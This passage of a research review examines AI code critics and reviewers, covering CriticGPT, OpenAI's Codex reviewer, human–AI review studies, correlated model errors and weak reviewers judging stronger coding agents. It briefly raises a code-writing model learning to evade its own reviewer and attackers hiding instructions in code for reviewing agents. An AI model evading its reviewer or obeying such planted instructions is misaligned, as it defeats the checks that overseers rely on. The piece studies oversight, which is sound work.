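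McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was an imbalance in compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts. The researchers would then have spent 200 attempts on finding the passing program, while a critic of about the same ability would have only one attempt at recognising it as correct.

This explanation seems incomplete. It took many attempts to find the passing program, but the failing one took no special effort to produce, and the critic couldn't find what was wrong with that either. Perhaps the problems were too hard for the critic. This would fit the argument that a model with the knowledge to spot a bug might not have written it.

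Both explanations are bad news for critics that must keep pace with better code writers. Taking many samples and keeping one that passes the tests is a crude way of making a model act like a stronger code writer. This experiment, the one in which the critic made no clear difference, is therefore the paper's closest test of an unchanged critic against an improved writer.

The test is too limited to support a firm conclusion. It could easily have missed a small real benefit, and a later critic with the search might have done better. The researchers say they did not study in depth what would happen if the critic had more compute. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an experiment on 1,000 pull requests in which combining several AI reviews improved F1, a score that balances precision and recall, by up to 43.67%. That supports giving the critic more compute, but it doesn't show whether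 a person given the combined review would judge the code more accurately.

False complaints are especially dangerous when a contractor must choose between two programs, one of which has passed every test. If the critic claims to have found a serious bug in that program, the claim is probably wrong, but the contractor can't run the program to check. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts can make models more likely to criticise correct code, or to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. Asking the critic to think harder could therefore make the contractor's choice more difficult.

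### Later studies of people checking code

No one appears to have repeated the competition test with human judges and a newer critic. But researchers have measured how well people check code with other kinds of AI help, and most of the results are disappointing.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the experiment most like critique assistance. They inserted 48 issues, ranging from poor documentation to logic errors, into small Java and Python programs. Then 29 developers carried out 72 reviews, some from scratch and others starting from a review written by GPT-4. Developers found a median of half the inserted issues in both cases. With GPT-4's review, they reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly low in severity, and they saved no time.

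GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the inserted issues on average. Developers who were given these reviews found about 50%. They would have reached about 71% if they had kept GPT-4's findings and found half of the remaining issues. Their comments clustered around the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned, so they added very little to what it had found. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments.

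In a third condition, developers received a review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers had prepared it, but developers believed that an automated tool had written it. Developers usually reported all the issues, which suggests that a critic with much better recall would help people a lot. But every comment about an inserted issue was correct, so this condition could not test whether developers would have accepted false ones. Developers saved no time even with this review, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

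Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code. Teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than teams that could use ChatGPT. People had written the code, and the teams decided for themselves how to use ChatGPT. The events took place in 2024, so the result is evidence about general-purpose chatbots of that time, not trained critics.

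*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for debugging. Programmers working without AI produced more correct solutions and fewer incorrect ones than those who used it, although novices did better with AI. A critic that improves a beginner's judgement may therefore help an expert very little, or even hinder them.

People may also struggle to judge the checks that are supposed to make code easier to review. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied assertions, short statements that test whether a function's output is acceptable. In one example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The assertion should have skipped only comparisons of an entry with itself, but it skipped all pairs with equal values, so it would have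 treated two identical numbers as not close.

In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Poor explanations made programmers less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. An independent check such as a test run can show whether a program satisfies an assertion, but someone still has to notice when the assertion itself is wrong.

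The experiment shows that written help can increase a judge's confidence without improving the judgement. It doesn't directly test critique assistance, because these explanations described the assertions rather than criticising them.

Outside code, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage for two simple ways of helping people judge GPT-4's answers. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which people and a model had done better together than either did alone. Part of that success probably came from participants who knew things the model didn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. If the same is true of code, some of today's human–critic teams may do well because the developer knows the software better than the critic does. Tests on current models could then overestimate how much the person will add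 later.

None of the coding studies used a critic trained like CriticGPT or compared increasingly strong assistants on increasingly difficult code. The studies give reason to doubt that people automatically benefit from AI comments, but they can't show whether a better critic would have closed the gap on hard problems.

### How far the CriticGPT results go

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. The average answer in its training data was only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the critic couldn't open other files or explore a repository. McAleese and colleagues also did not study complex bugs spread across many lines of a program. Comments on individual passages may be a poor way to explain such bugs, even if the critic notices them.

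Using human-made bugs also limits what we can learn from the results about real code writers. The researchers suggest training models to insert bugs instead, which might produce errors closer to the ones models make naturally. This could also make it possible to plot a size curve on which the bugs become subtler as the models grow. However, a model trying to hide a bug may still behave differently from one making an unintentional mistake.

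CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but McAleese and colleagues say the rate was still quite high. OpenAI adds that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug, and that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert to judge correctly with a critic's help.

The researchers also never tested whether critique assistance leads to a model that writes better code. That would have required running RLHF twice, once with critics helping the raters and once without, and comparing the code that the two models wrote. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and that better data would produce a better model. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its rating process. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies of oversight methods in real use track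 the quality of the resulting models.

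## OpenAI's Codex reviewer: one model writes the code and reviews it

CriticGPT could read only the short program it was given. The reviewer that OpenAI later built into its coding system, Codex, can open any file in a repository and run code before it comments. Trębacz and colleagues, who described the reviewer in December 2025, say that research such as CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for everyday use. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the models that also write code for Codex users, so it is a matched critic in commercial use. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

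Most earlier review tools showed the model only the diff, the lines a change adds or removes, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct by itself and still break something in another file that depends on it. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

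OpenAI also runs automated checks while it trains the code writer, and it sets them up differently from the deployed reviewer. These checks can be over-sensitive, because missing an error matters more in training than raising a false alarm. They can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to guess what a developer intended, and someone has to read whatever it writes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both jobs could fail at both. Their published figures describe the deployed reviewer, so they don't show how well the training checks work.

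### When a comment is worth making

The researchers accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models and found that they often judged correct code to have failed its requirements.

Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as an expected value:

value of a comment = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

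- P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong.
- C_saved is the cost that the developer avoids by fixing the problem now.
- C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, which the developer pays whether or not it is right.
- C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong comment does, for example by prompting a needless change.

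Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed bug would waste ten hours, checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes one more hour. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. A comment about a typo might save only a few minutes, less time than it takes to check, so it isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right. The researchers give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

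The verification term matters most for keeping pace, because better code writers may well leave more subtle bugs that take a long time to check. If the same ten-hour bug were so subtle that a developer needed five hours to check the comment, the break-even probability would rise from 14% to about 55%. A reviewer that follows the rule should therefore report fewer of the subtle bugs it suspects, even if it can detect them as well as before.

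Checking a comment can take a long time. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment and discovering only after an hour of investigating that Codex was right. Even the experienced software engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

Developers can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical problems or everything it finds, and they can set different rules for different parts of a repository. A team could reasonably tolerate many more false alarms in its payment code than in an internal script.

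### What authors did with the comments

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's code and that oversight is not becoming meaningfully weaker.

The seven-point difference could mean that the reviewer is worse at judging code from its own model. It could also mean that Codex writes better code, because precision falls when there are fewer bugs to find. A fairly small improvement in the code would be enough to explain the difference. For example, a fall in the share of flawed pull requests from 20% to about 16% would lower the rate from 53% to 46% if authors acted on every correct comment, ignored every wrong one, and received at most one comment per pull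 request.

People may also respond differently to comments on code they didn't write. Someone who asked Codex for a quick experiment may abandon it when the reviewer finds a problem. Someone who doesn't understand the code may ignore a correct comment, or accept a wrong one and let Codex make the change. People probably also give Codex different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and the researchers acknowledge this kind of bias in the comparison.

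None of these percentages measures recall. A bug the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it can't affect the share of comments that authors act on. If Codex began to write bugs its reviewer couldn't detect, the 36% figure might fall, and the drop would look the same as an improvement in the code.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but say there is "no clean direct measurement of this". They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later. This is closer to a measure of missed flaws, although a better code writer could produce the same trend without the reviewer's help. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without its data.

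### How much computation a review needs

If finding a fault takes much less computation than writing a correct change, a company could check everything its models write and use more computation to review difficult code.

Trębacz and colleagues tested this by varying how many tokens GPT-5.1-Codex could spend on a review and measuring how many known issues it found at each budget. The issues came from comments that an earlier reviewer model had made on OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed as correct.

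The reviewer found a large share of the known high-severity issues even with a small fraction of the tokens the code writer used. More tokens mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code as its token budget shrank.

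The second result suggests that AI reviewers could fall behind the models that write code. A model had already found each issue in the test, but finding the issues again took more computation in Codex's code than in human-written code. Codex may make subtler mistakes than people do, or a model may have more trouble spotting its own mistakes. The researchers suggest only that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check.

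The test set may also overstate how good the reviewer is. It leaves out bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people checking its comments missed, so a reviewer could find 90% of the listed issues and still miss most of the bugs in the code. The omitted bugs matter most if the writer and reviewer have the same weaknesses. The researchers also couldn't score new problems that the reviewer found when it had more time, because nobody had checked whether they were real.

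In other setups, checking costs more relative to writing. In the programming-contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a solution from GPT-5.5 cost $0.19 on average, and self-review raised the total to $0.31. For Opus 4.7, self-review raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.39 and left the pass rate unchanged. These costs aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the reviewers had to return a complete program, which uses more tokens than a short comment.

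### Equal ability and shared blind spots

When the same model writes and reviews the code, the reviewer is never a generation behind the writer. The reviewer also starts with a finished change and only has to review it, so it may catch mistakes the model made while working on something else.

A reviewer as capable as the writer helps much less when a mistake comes from a false assumption. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that a library function returns sorted results. It will write code that relies on the order, and will probably approve that code on review for the same reason. Running the code might reveal the problem if the reviewer tests the right case.

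Trębacz also raises the more worrying possibility that the code writer might come to write code in ways its reviewer doesn't catch. She considers this a particular risk when one model does both jobs.

One remedy is to have another company's model review the code. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found signs that models' mistakes are becoming more similar.

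Their measure, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often just because they are both right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will still be both right or both wrong on 82% of them. The formula removes the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

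The researchers calculate it from multiple-choice questions. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to them. Chance agreement is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly.

In an invented example, two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.7. By chance, both choose the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the same wrong option with probability 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.03, so chance agreement is 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a higher score means their mistakes are more alike.

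Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes tended to be. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend.

They also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

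A second reviewer can lose most of its benefit if it misses many of the same bugs as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are independent, only 9% of bugs get past both, compared with 30% if they miss exactly the same bugs.

Goel and colleagues did not test code, and a model that runs a test might still recognise a mistake it would have made itself. Their results are a reason to expect less from a second company's reviewer as models improve, but we can't use them to estimate how much less.

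*When Does a Second Model Help?* tested adding a second model as a reviewer on 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the code modules, Opus was the better reviewer, even though it had written them.

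Planted errors are a weak test of shared blind spots because they don't come from the code writer's own misunderstandings. The review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta used errors the models had made themselves. Opus 5.5 was worse at catching its own errors than other models' errors, while OpenAI's models were mostly just more lenient with their own code. The experiment included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1, whereas OpenAI's figures for the Codex reviewer stop at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the experiment used a different review setup, so it can't show how the Codex reviewer performs with the newer models.

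### Can a model choose the best of its own programs?

A model that both writes and reviews code can also write several programs for the same problem, criticise each one and submit the one it rates highest. Running a test suite on the programs then shows whether it chose well. This measures self-criticism without relying on how human authors respond to review comments.

Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had some success with this method in *OpenCodeReasoning-II*. They trained models of three sizes, first to write code and then to both write and criticise it. The critiques in the training data came from another model, QwQ-32B. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and judged each one right or wrong. The researchers then kept the program with the shortest critique among those judged right, because long reasoning often goes with a wrong answer.

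The highest possible score is the share of problems for which at least one of the ten programs was correct. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that self-critique achieved:

| Model size and language | Average single program | Chosen by self-critique | At least one of ten correct | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Python | 55.2% | 60.2% | 67.7% | 40% |
| 14 billion, Python | 58.6% | 60.6% | 72.0% | 15% |
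| 32 billion, Python | 61.3% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 43% |
| 7 billion, C++ | 51.8% | 54.1% | 69.9% | 13% |
| 14 billion, C++ | 56.4% | 58.4% | 69.5% | 15% |
| 32 billion, C++ | 59.8% | 60.6% | 73.1% | 6% |

Self-critique helped every model, but the benefit did not grow steadily with size. The largest model gained the most in Python and the least in C++. When the researchers let it choose from up to 100 programs, its score soon stopped rising, even though the chance that at least one program was correct kept growing.

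The method was weakest on hard problems, where a reviewer would be most useful. The largest model judged all ten of its Python programs correctly on 92.5% of easy problems but only 17.1% of hard ones. Judging all ten correctly is a strict standard, since a critic that was right about each program 84% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it about 17% of the time. The drop from easy to hard problems is still very large.

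Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, found that a similar procedure did not improve their model's score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using 80% of the data to reward it for writing working programs and 20% to reward it for judging programs correctly. The model then wrote ten programs for each problem and criticised each one 64 times, and the researchers chose the program it had most often judged correct.

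Repeating a critique 64 times should average out occasional slips but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The result therefore fits a model that consistently misjudges its own programs, but it would also fit one whose verdicts are little better than guesses.

The critique training did make the model better at writing code. Its score on the same benchmark rose from 54.2% to 59.0%, compared with 56.6% for a version trained only on writing code. Ruan and colleagues think the model learned to check its work while reasoning towards an answer, but could not check it later when it saw only the finished program. Lu and colleagues suspected much the same of strong reasoning models.

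But the explanation can't apply to every model, because the models Ahmad and colleagues tested did gain from judging their finished programs. Those models were larger and had learned from full written critiques, whereas Ruan and colleagues rewarded only a correct final verdict. Neither experiment tests these two differences separately. Together, the experiments suggest that a company can't assume a model that writes good code will also judge its own work well, even if it was trained to do both.

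### More code than people can read

The volume of code can overwhelm human reviewers even if the AI reviewer keeps pace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Each human reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before.

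Human reviewers coped mainly by writing less about each pull request. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while humans still approved about half without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and silently approved about twice as many as before.

Like the revert rate, the share of pull requests that developers merged showed no clear sign of trouble. He and colleagues call it "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when approval has become easier to get. The researchers also found no increase in bug-fix pull requests in the two weeks after AI-written changes, though their data could not link a fix to the change that caused the bug.

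People at other companies and projects also seem to be paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to about half their early 2024 level. AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how many pull requests each contributor had submitted.

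*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is probably below 61%.

When people do review AI-written code, it may take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of almost 279,000 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

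### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring people to inspect most code. Some developers already work this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM that humans must not review the code.

Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through a team, faster and more cheaply than people. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of working hours on review. Citing research at Microsoft, he argues that human reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors, even in code written by other people.

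Monperrus considers it a dead end to have AI write the code and people review it. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle mistake, and a busy reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. The review then slows everyone down and gives a false sense of security. He would have an independent agent review routine changes, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must take legal responsibility.

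Much human review has probably become a formality, as he argues. The silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues are good evidence of this, and the steady revert rate at that company gives some support to the idea that less human attention need not cause an immediate disaster. But this doesn't show that agents can take over the job, because much of his evidence is about how well they complete programming tasks, which is different from judging whether code is correct. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Opus 5.5 completed most of the requests as a code writer but accepted most of the wrong code as a reviewer.

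Monperrus recognises that a model may overlook vulnerabilities it tends to create. He recommends specialised reviewers for security and, more generally, suggests requiring several agents, potentially based on different models, to agree before a change goes through. This would help, but results from Goel and colleagues suggest that different models may be less independent than their number implies. Monperrus also acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the problem of attackers hiding instructions in code to manipulate the agent that reads it.

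AI review may not ease the workload of the people who still review code. Developers surveyed for *Level Up!* reported that it improved quality and speed, but those who had adopted it were no less likely to struggle to keep up with the volume of reviews. The surveyed developers also worried about relying on it too much. Trębacz and colleagues similarly worry that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that code is safe.

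The hardest problem with Monperrus's proposal is deciding which changes a person should still see. He would send people the changes that agents flag as uncertain or that cross a set risk threshold. But an agent that misses a bug will often be confident that the code is fine, so no one will look at the change unless it crosses the risk threshold. A company could estimate how often this happens by asking people to review a random sample of the changes that agents approved without comment. The estimate would be a minimum, because people would miss some bugs too, but it would include the failures that OpenAI's comment figures leave out.

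## Weaker reviewers judging stronger coding agents

An older or smaller reviewer from another company would cost less than a matched critic and might not miss the same errors as the code writer, but it would be judging code from a more capable model. Zhou and colleagues found that a weaker checker missed most of a strong model's errors in mathematics. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested weaker reviewers on code and varied what the reviewers could see before deciding.

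### The patches and the reviewers

The code writers were coding agents, models that can search a repository, edit files and run commands. Each agent received an issue describing a bug or missing feature in an open-source project and submitted a patch, a set of changes meant to resolve it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the main set of 154 submissions across ten Python projects, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro produced another 59. The issues came from SWE-bench, a benchmark with official tests that the agents never see. The researchers used those tests to decide which submissions were correct.

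By that standard, 101 of GPT-5.4's 154 submissions were defective. Sixteen changed no code, nine broke something that had worked before, and the other 76 left out something the issue required. Omissions are awkward for a critic such as CriticGPT, which worked by quoting a passage and commenting on it, because missing code can't be quoted.

One of the omissions was in Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make Django's "isnull" database filter accept only the values True and False. GPT-5.4 added a line that raised an error if the value was "not in (True, False)". But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted the number 1.

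A reviewer could easily approve this patch. It changed the right function, the new line reads naturally, and the agent added a test. The test used the value 1, so running it should have exposed the mistake. But the agent's attempts to run it failed for reasons unrelated to the code, and the agent finished on the last of its 12 allowed turns.

With more than the 12 turns it was allowed, GPT-5.4 might have run its test and fixed the bug, so some of these defects may reflect unfinished work rather than the subtle errors that remain in a strong model's finished work. Under the same turn limit on a separate set of 120 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 submitted no change on 97, and all 23 patches it submitted were correct.

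Six models reviewed the work, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They could not open the repository or run anything. Each reviewer also acted as the judge, voting accept, reject or uncertain five times on each submission, and the majority of its votes decided the verdict. Guo and colleagues call these reviewers weak because they are smaller or older than GPT-5.4, but did not measure how well each would have resolved the issues itself.

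### More to read, but no better judgement

When reviewers saw only the issue and the patch, they accepted almost everything. Guo and colleagues made their design choices on 32 of the GPT-5.4 submissions, all for Django. Llama-8B accepted all nine omissions in that set, and GPT-4.1 had a recall of only 0.27. On other tasks, Llama-8B accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no changes.

Showing reviewers the full record of the agent's work didn't solve the problem. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions this way. A long record contains many sensible steps and confident statements, and the reviewer still has to work out what is missing.

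The researchers next organised the evidence with software that matched the changed code to the requirements in the issue and added warnings about possible gaps. Nothing checked whether the warnings were right. On the Django patch, the software added a note that this way of testing for True or False "can be surprising for 0/1". Llama-8B, which had voted unanimously to accept the patch when it saw only the code, now voted unanimously to reject it.

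Llama-8B also rejected about three-quarters of GPT-5.4's correct patches when it had notes like these. In another set of tasks, a correct patch for a PHP project received warnings because it edited a test file and because the agent's log contained error messages. Those errors occurred because the testing program wasn't installed, so they had no bearing on whether the patch was correct.

The table shows results for the 122 submissions that the researchers held back, of which 90 were defective and 32 correct. The last two columns are from a further condition in which reviewers also learned the official test results.

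| Reviewer | Recall, unchecked notes | False-alarm rate, unchecked notes | Recall, official results | False-alarm rate, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

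Unchecked notes made reviewers much more likely to reject patches, but the reviewers still could hardly tell correct patches from defective ones. No reviewer in the table had a rejection rate more than 10 percentage points higher for defective patches than for correct ones. Llama-8B rejected correct patches slightly more often than defective ones, so it did no better than if it had rejected 70% of the patches at random.

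Going from five votes to 11 didn't help much either, changing the share of correct decisions by only one to three points on average.

Reviewers did much better when the notes named the real fault. The researchers deleted one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. With ordinary notes, Llama-8B caught 7% of the omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. When the notes named the missing piece, both models caught all of them.

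However, the piece named as missing really was missing every time, so a reviewer that treated whatever it read as true would also have caught everything. When Guo and colleagues had a model guess what was missing from real patches, the false alarms returned.

### Why the official results are an upper bound

The researchers then told reviewers whether each submission had passed the official tests. For each reviewer, they used the 32 Django submissions to choose whether to include the unchecked warnings, then applied that choice to the other 122. Five of the six reviewers improved on both recall and false alarms, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged every submission correctly. Three of the reviewers also judged Gemini's submissions and made one mistake between them.

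But these same tests determined which submissions counted as correct, so the reviewers had effectively received the answer. A one-line program would have scored 100% by following the rule in the published prompt, which tells reviewers to reject a patch if the relevant tests failed, and to accept it if the tests passed and they see no concrete problem.

Guo and colleagues therefore describe this as an upper bound on what a weak reviewer could achieve if given a decisive check. A developer asking an agent to fix a new bug has no official tests for the fix. The condition mostly tests whether a reviewer can read a decisive answer and act on it.

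Some reviewers couldn't interpret test results reliably. Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected 47% of the correct patches. The researchers examined 198 of its mistaken votes and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited, for example by claiming that the official tests had failed while quoting a line that reported a pass. Llama-8B made the same mistake in all five votes on the PHP patch, apparently because the issue described the original bug in such detail. Guo and colleagues sensibly recommend letting software act on a decisive test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

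The paper calls the property that matters "groundability". A disputed requirement is groundable if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle whether the patch meets it. For the Django patch, the dispute is whether the filter rejects the number 1, which a short test can settle.

Tests may help weaker reviewers keep pace with stronger coding agents, because a test's result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. A better code writer may make more plausible mistakes, but a test that exposes them will still fail. However, someone has to think of trying the input that reveals the mistake, such as the number 1. If stronger models fail only on cases that few people or models would think of, useful tests will become harder to write. An independent check makes the reviewer's job much easier, but whoever produces the check takes on part of the difficulty.

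### A review process without the official tests

To see how much of the upper bound they could reach in practice, the researchers built a process that uses only information available to a real team. They call it a cascade, because each submission moves on to the next stage only if the previous one could not decide:

1. If the submission changes no code, reject it.
2. Run a static check, which analyses the code without executing it. If the patch itself has introduced an error, such as using a name that nothing defines, reject it.
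3. Have Gemini-2.5-Pro write a test based on the issue and the patch, with up to three attempts. Run the test on the old code and keep it only if it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code. Accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
4. If there is still no decision, have Llama-8B review the patch and the available evidence, again with five votes. If it is uncertain, leave the decision open.

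In one successful case, the task was to make Django give uploaded files consistent access permissions. Gemini wrote a test that saved files in two ways and compared their permissions with the required value. One file had the wrong permissions under the old code, so the test failed, and the cascade kept it. The test passed on the patched code, and the cascade correctly accepted the patch.

Requiring the test to fail on the old code is an easy way to confirm that it checks behavior described in the issue. But a test for a regression, where a patch breaks something that used to work, should pass on the old code, so the cascade would discard it. The cascade also doesn't run the project's existing tests, which may catch some regressions.

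Besides the weak reviewer, the cascade depends on Gemini-2.5-Pro, which writes the tests and is one of the two code writers under review. When the cascade evaluates Gemini's patches, Gemini has written both the code and the test, so a misunderstanding of the issue could affect both.

### How little the cascade could tell apart

On the held-out GPT-5.4 submissions, the cascade rejected 76% of defective submissions (recall) and 66% of correct ones (false alarms). On Gemini's, it rejected 80% and 67%. It therefore rejected defective submissions only 10 to 13 percentage points more often than correct ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the GPT-5.4 figures overlap heavily, at 67–85% for recall and 49–81% for false alarms.

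The practical meaning is clearer in whole numbers. The cascade scored 121 of the 122 submissions, because one file was unavailable, and the published rates imply these counts:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 68 | 15 | 6 | 89 |
| Correct | 21 | 4 | 7 | 32 |

A developer who saw that the cascade had rejected a submission would learn almost nothing about whether it was defective. Of the rejected submissions, 76% were defective, compared with 74% of all submissions. Acceptance was no more informative, since 15 of the 19 accepted submissions were defective. Excluding undecided cases, the cascade rejected 82% of the defective submissions and 84% of the correct ones.

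Guo and colleagues report that every other practical method they tested either decided fewer cases than the cascade or had a higher error rate. But they don't seem to have compared the cascade with rejecting everything. Rejecting everything would have been wrong on 26% of these submissions, while the cascade was wrong on 33% of the ones it decided. On Gemini's submissions, the two error rates would have been about the same. Nobody would use a reviewer that rejects everything, and it does well here only because most of the submissions were defective.

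Even the recall of 0.76 slightly overstates the cascade's ability to find defects, because about 15 of the 68 defective submissions it rejected contained no changes, which takes no skill to detect. Without those submissions, recall falls to about 0.72, only six points above the false-alarm rate.

By contrast, Opus 5.5 accepted most patches in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but the gap between its recall and its false-alarm rate was slightly larger, at about 15 percentage points. The two experiments used different patches, so this doesn't show which is the better reviewer.

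### What one generated test can tell a reviewer

The cascade's first three stages decided 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to Llama-8B, so most of the decisions didn't rest on an independent check. Llama-8B made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

The generated tests did better, but they were mainly useful for rejecting patches. A patch that failed the test was defective 82% of the time, while one that passed was correct only 30% of the time.

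A patch that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes may still violate requirements the test doesn't check. In one Django case, the generated test checked only part of what the issue required, and the patch passed it but failed the official tests. Tests can also be too strict. On another issue, the generated test required behaviour that wasn't part of the issue, so even the official solution failed it.

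Both percentages come from very few patches, consistent with nine correct rejections out of 11 and three correct acceptances out of ten. About 70% of all GPT-5.4 submissions that changed any code were defective, so a failed test raised the probability of a defect only somewhat, and a pass made no visible difference. Guo and colleagues advise against accepting a patch because it passes one test, but their experiment still did so because they had fixed the procedure before running it on the held-out submissions.

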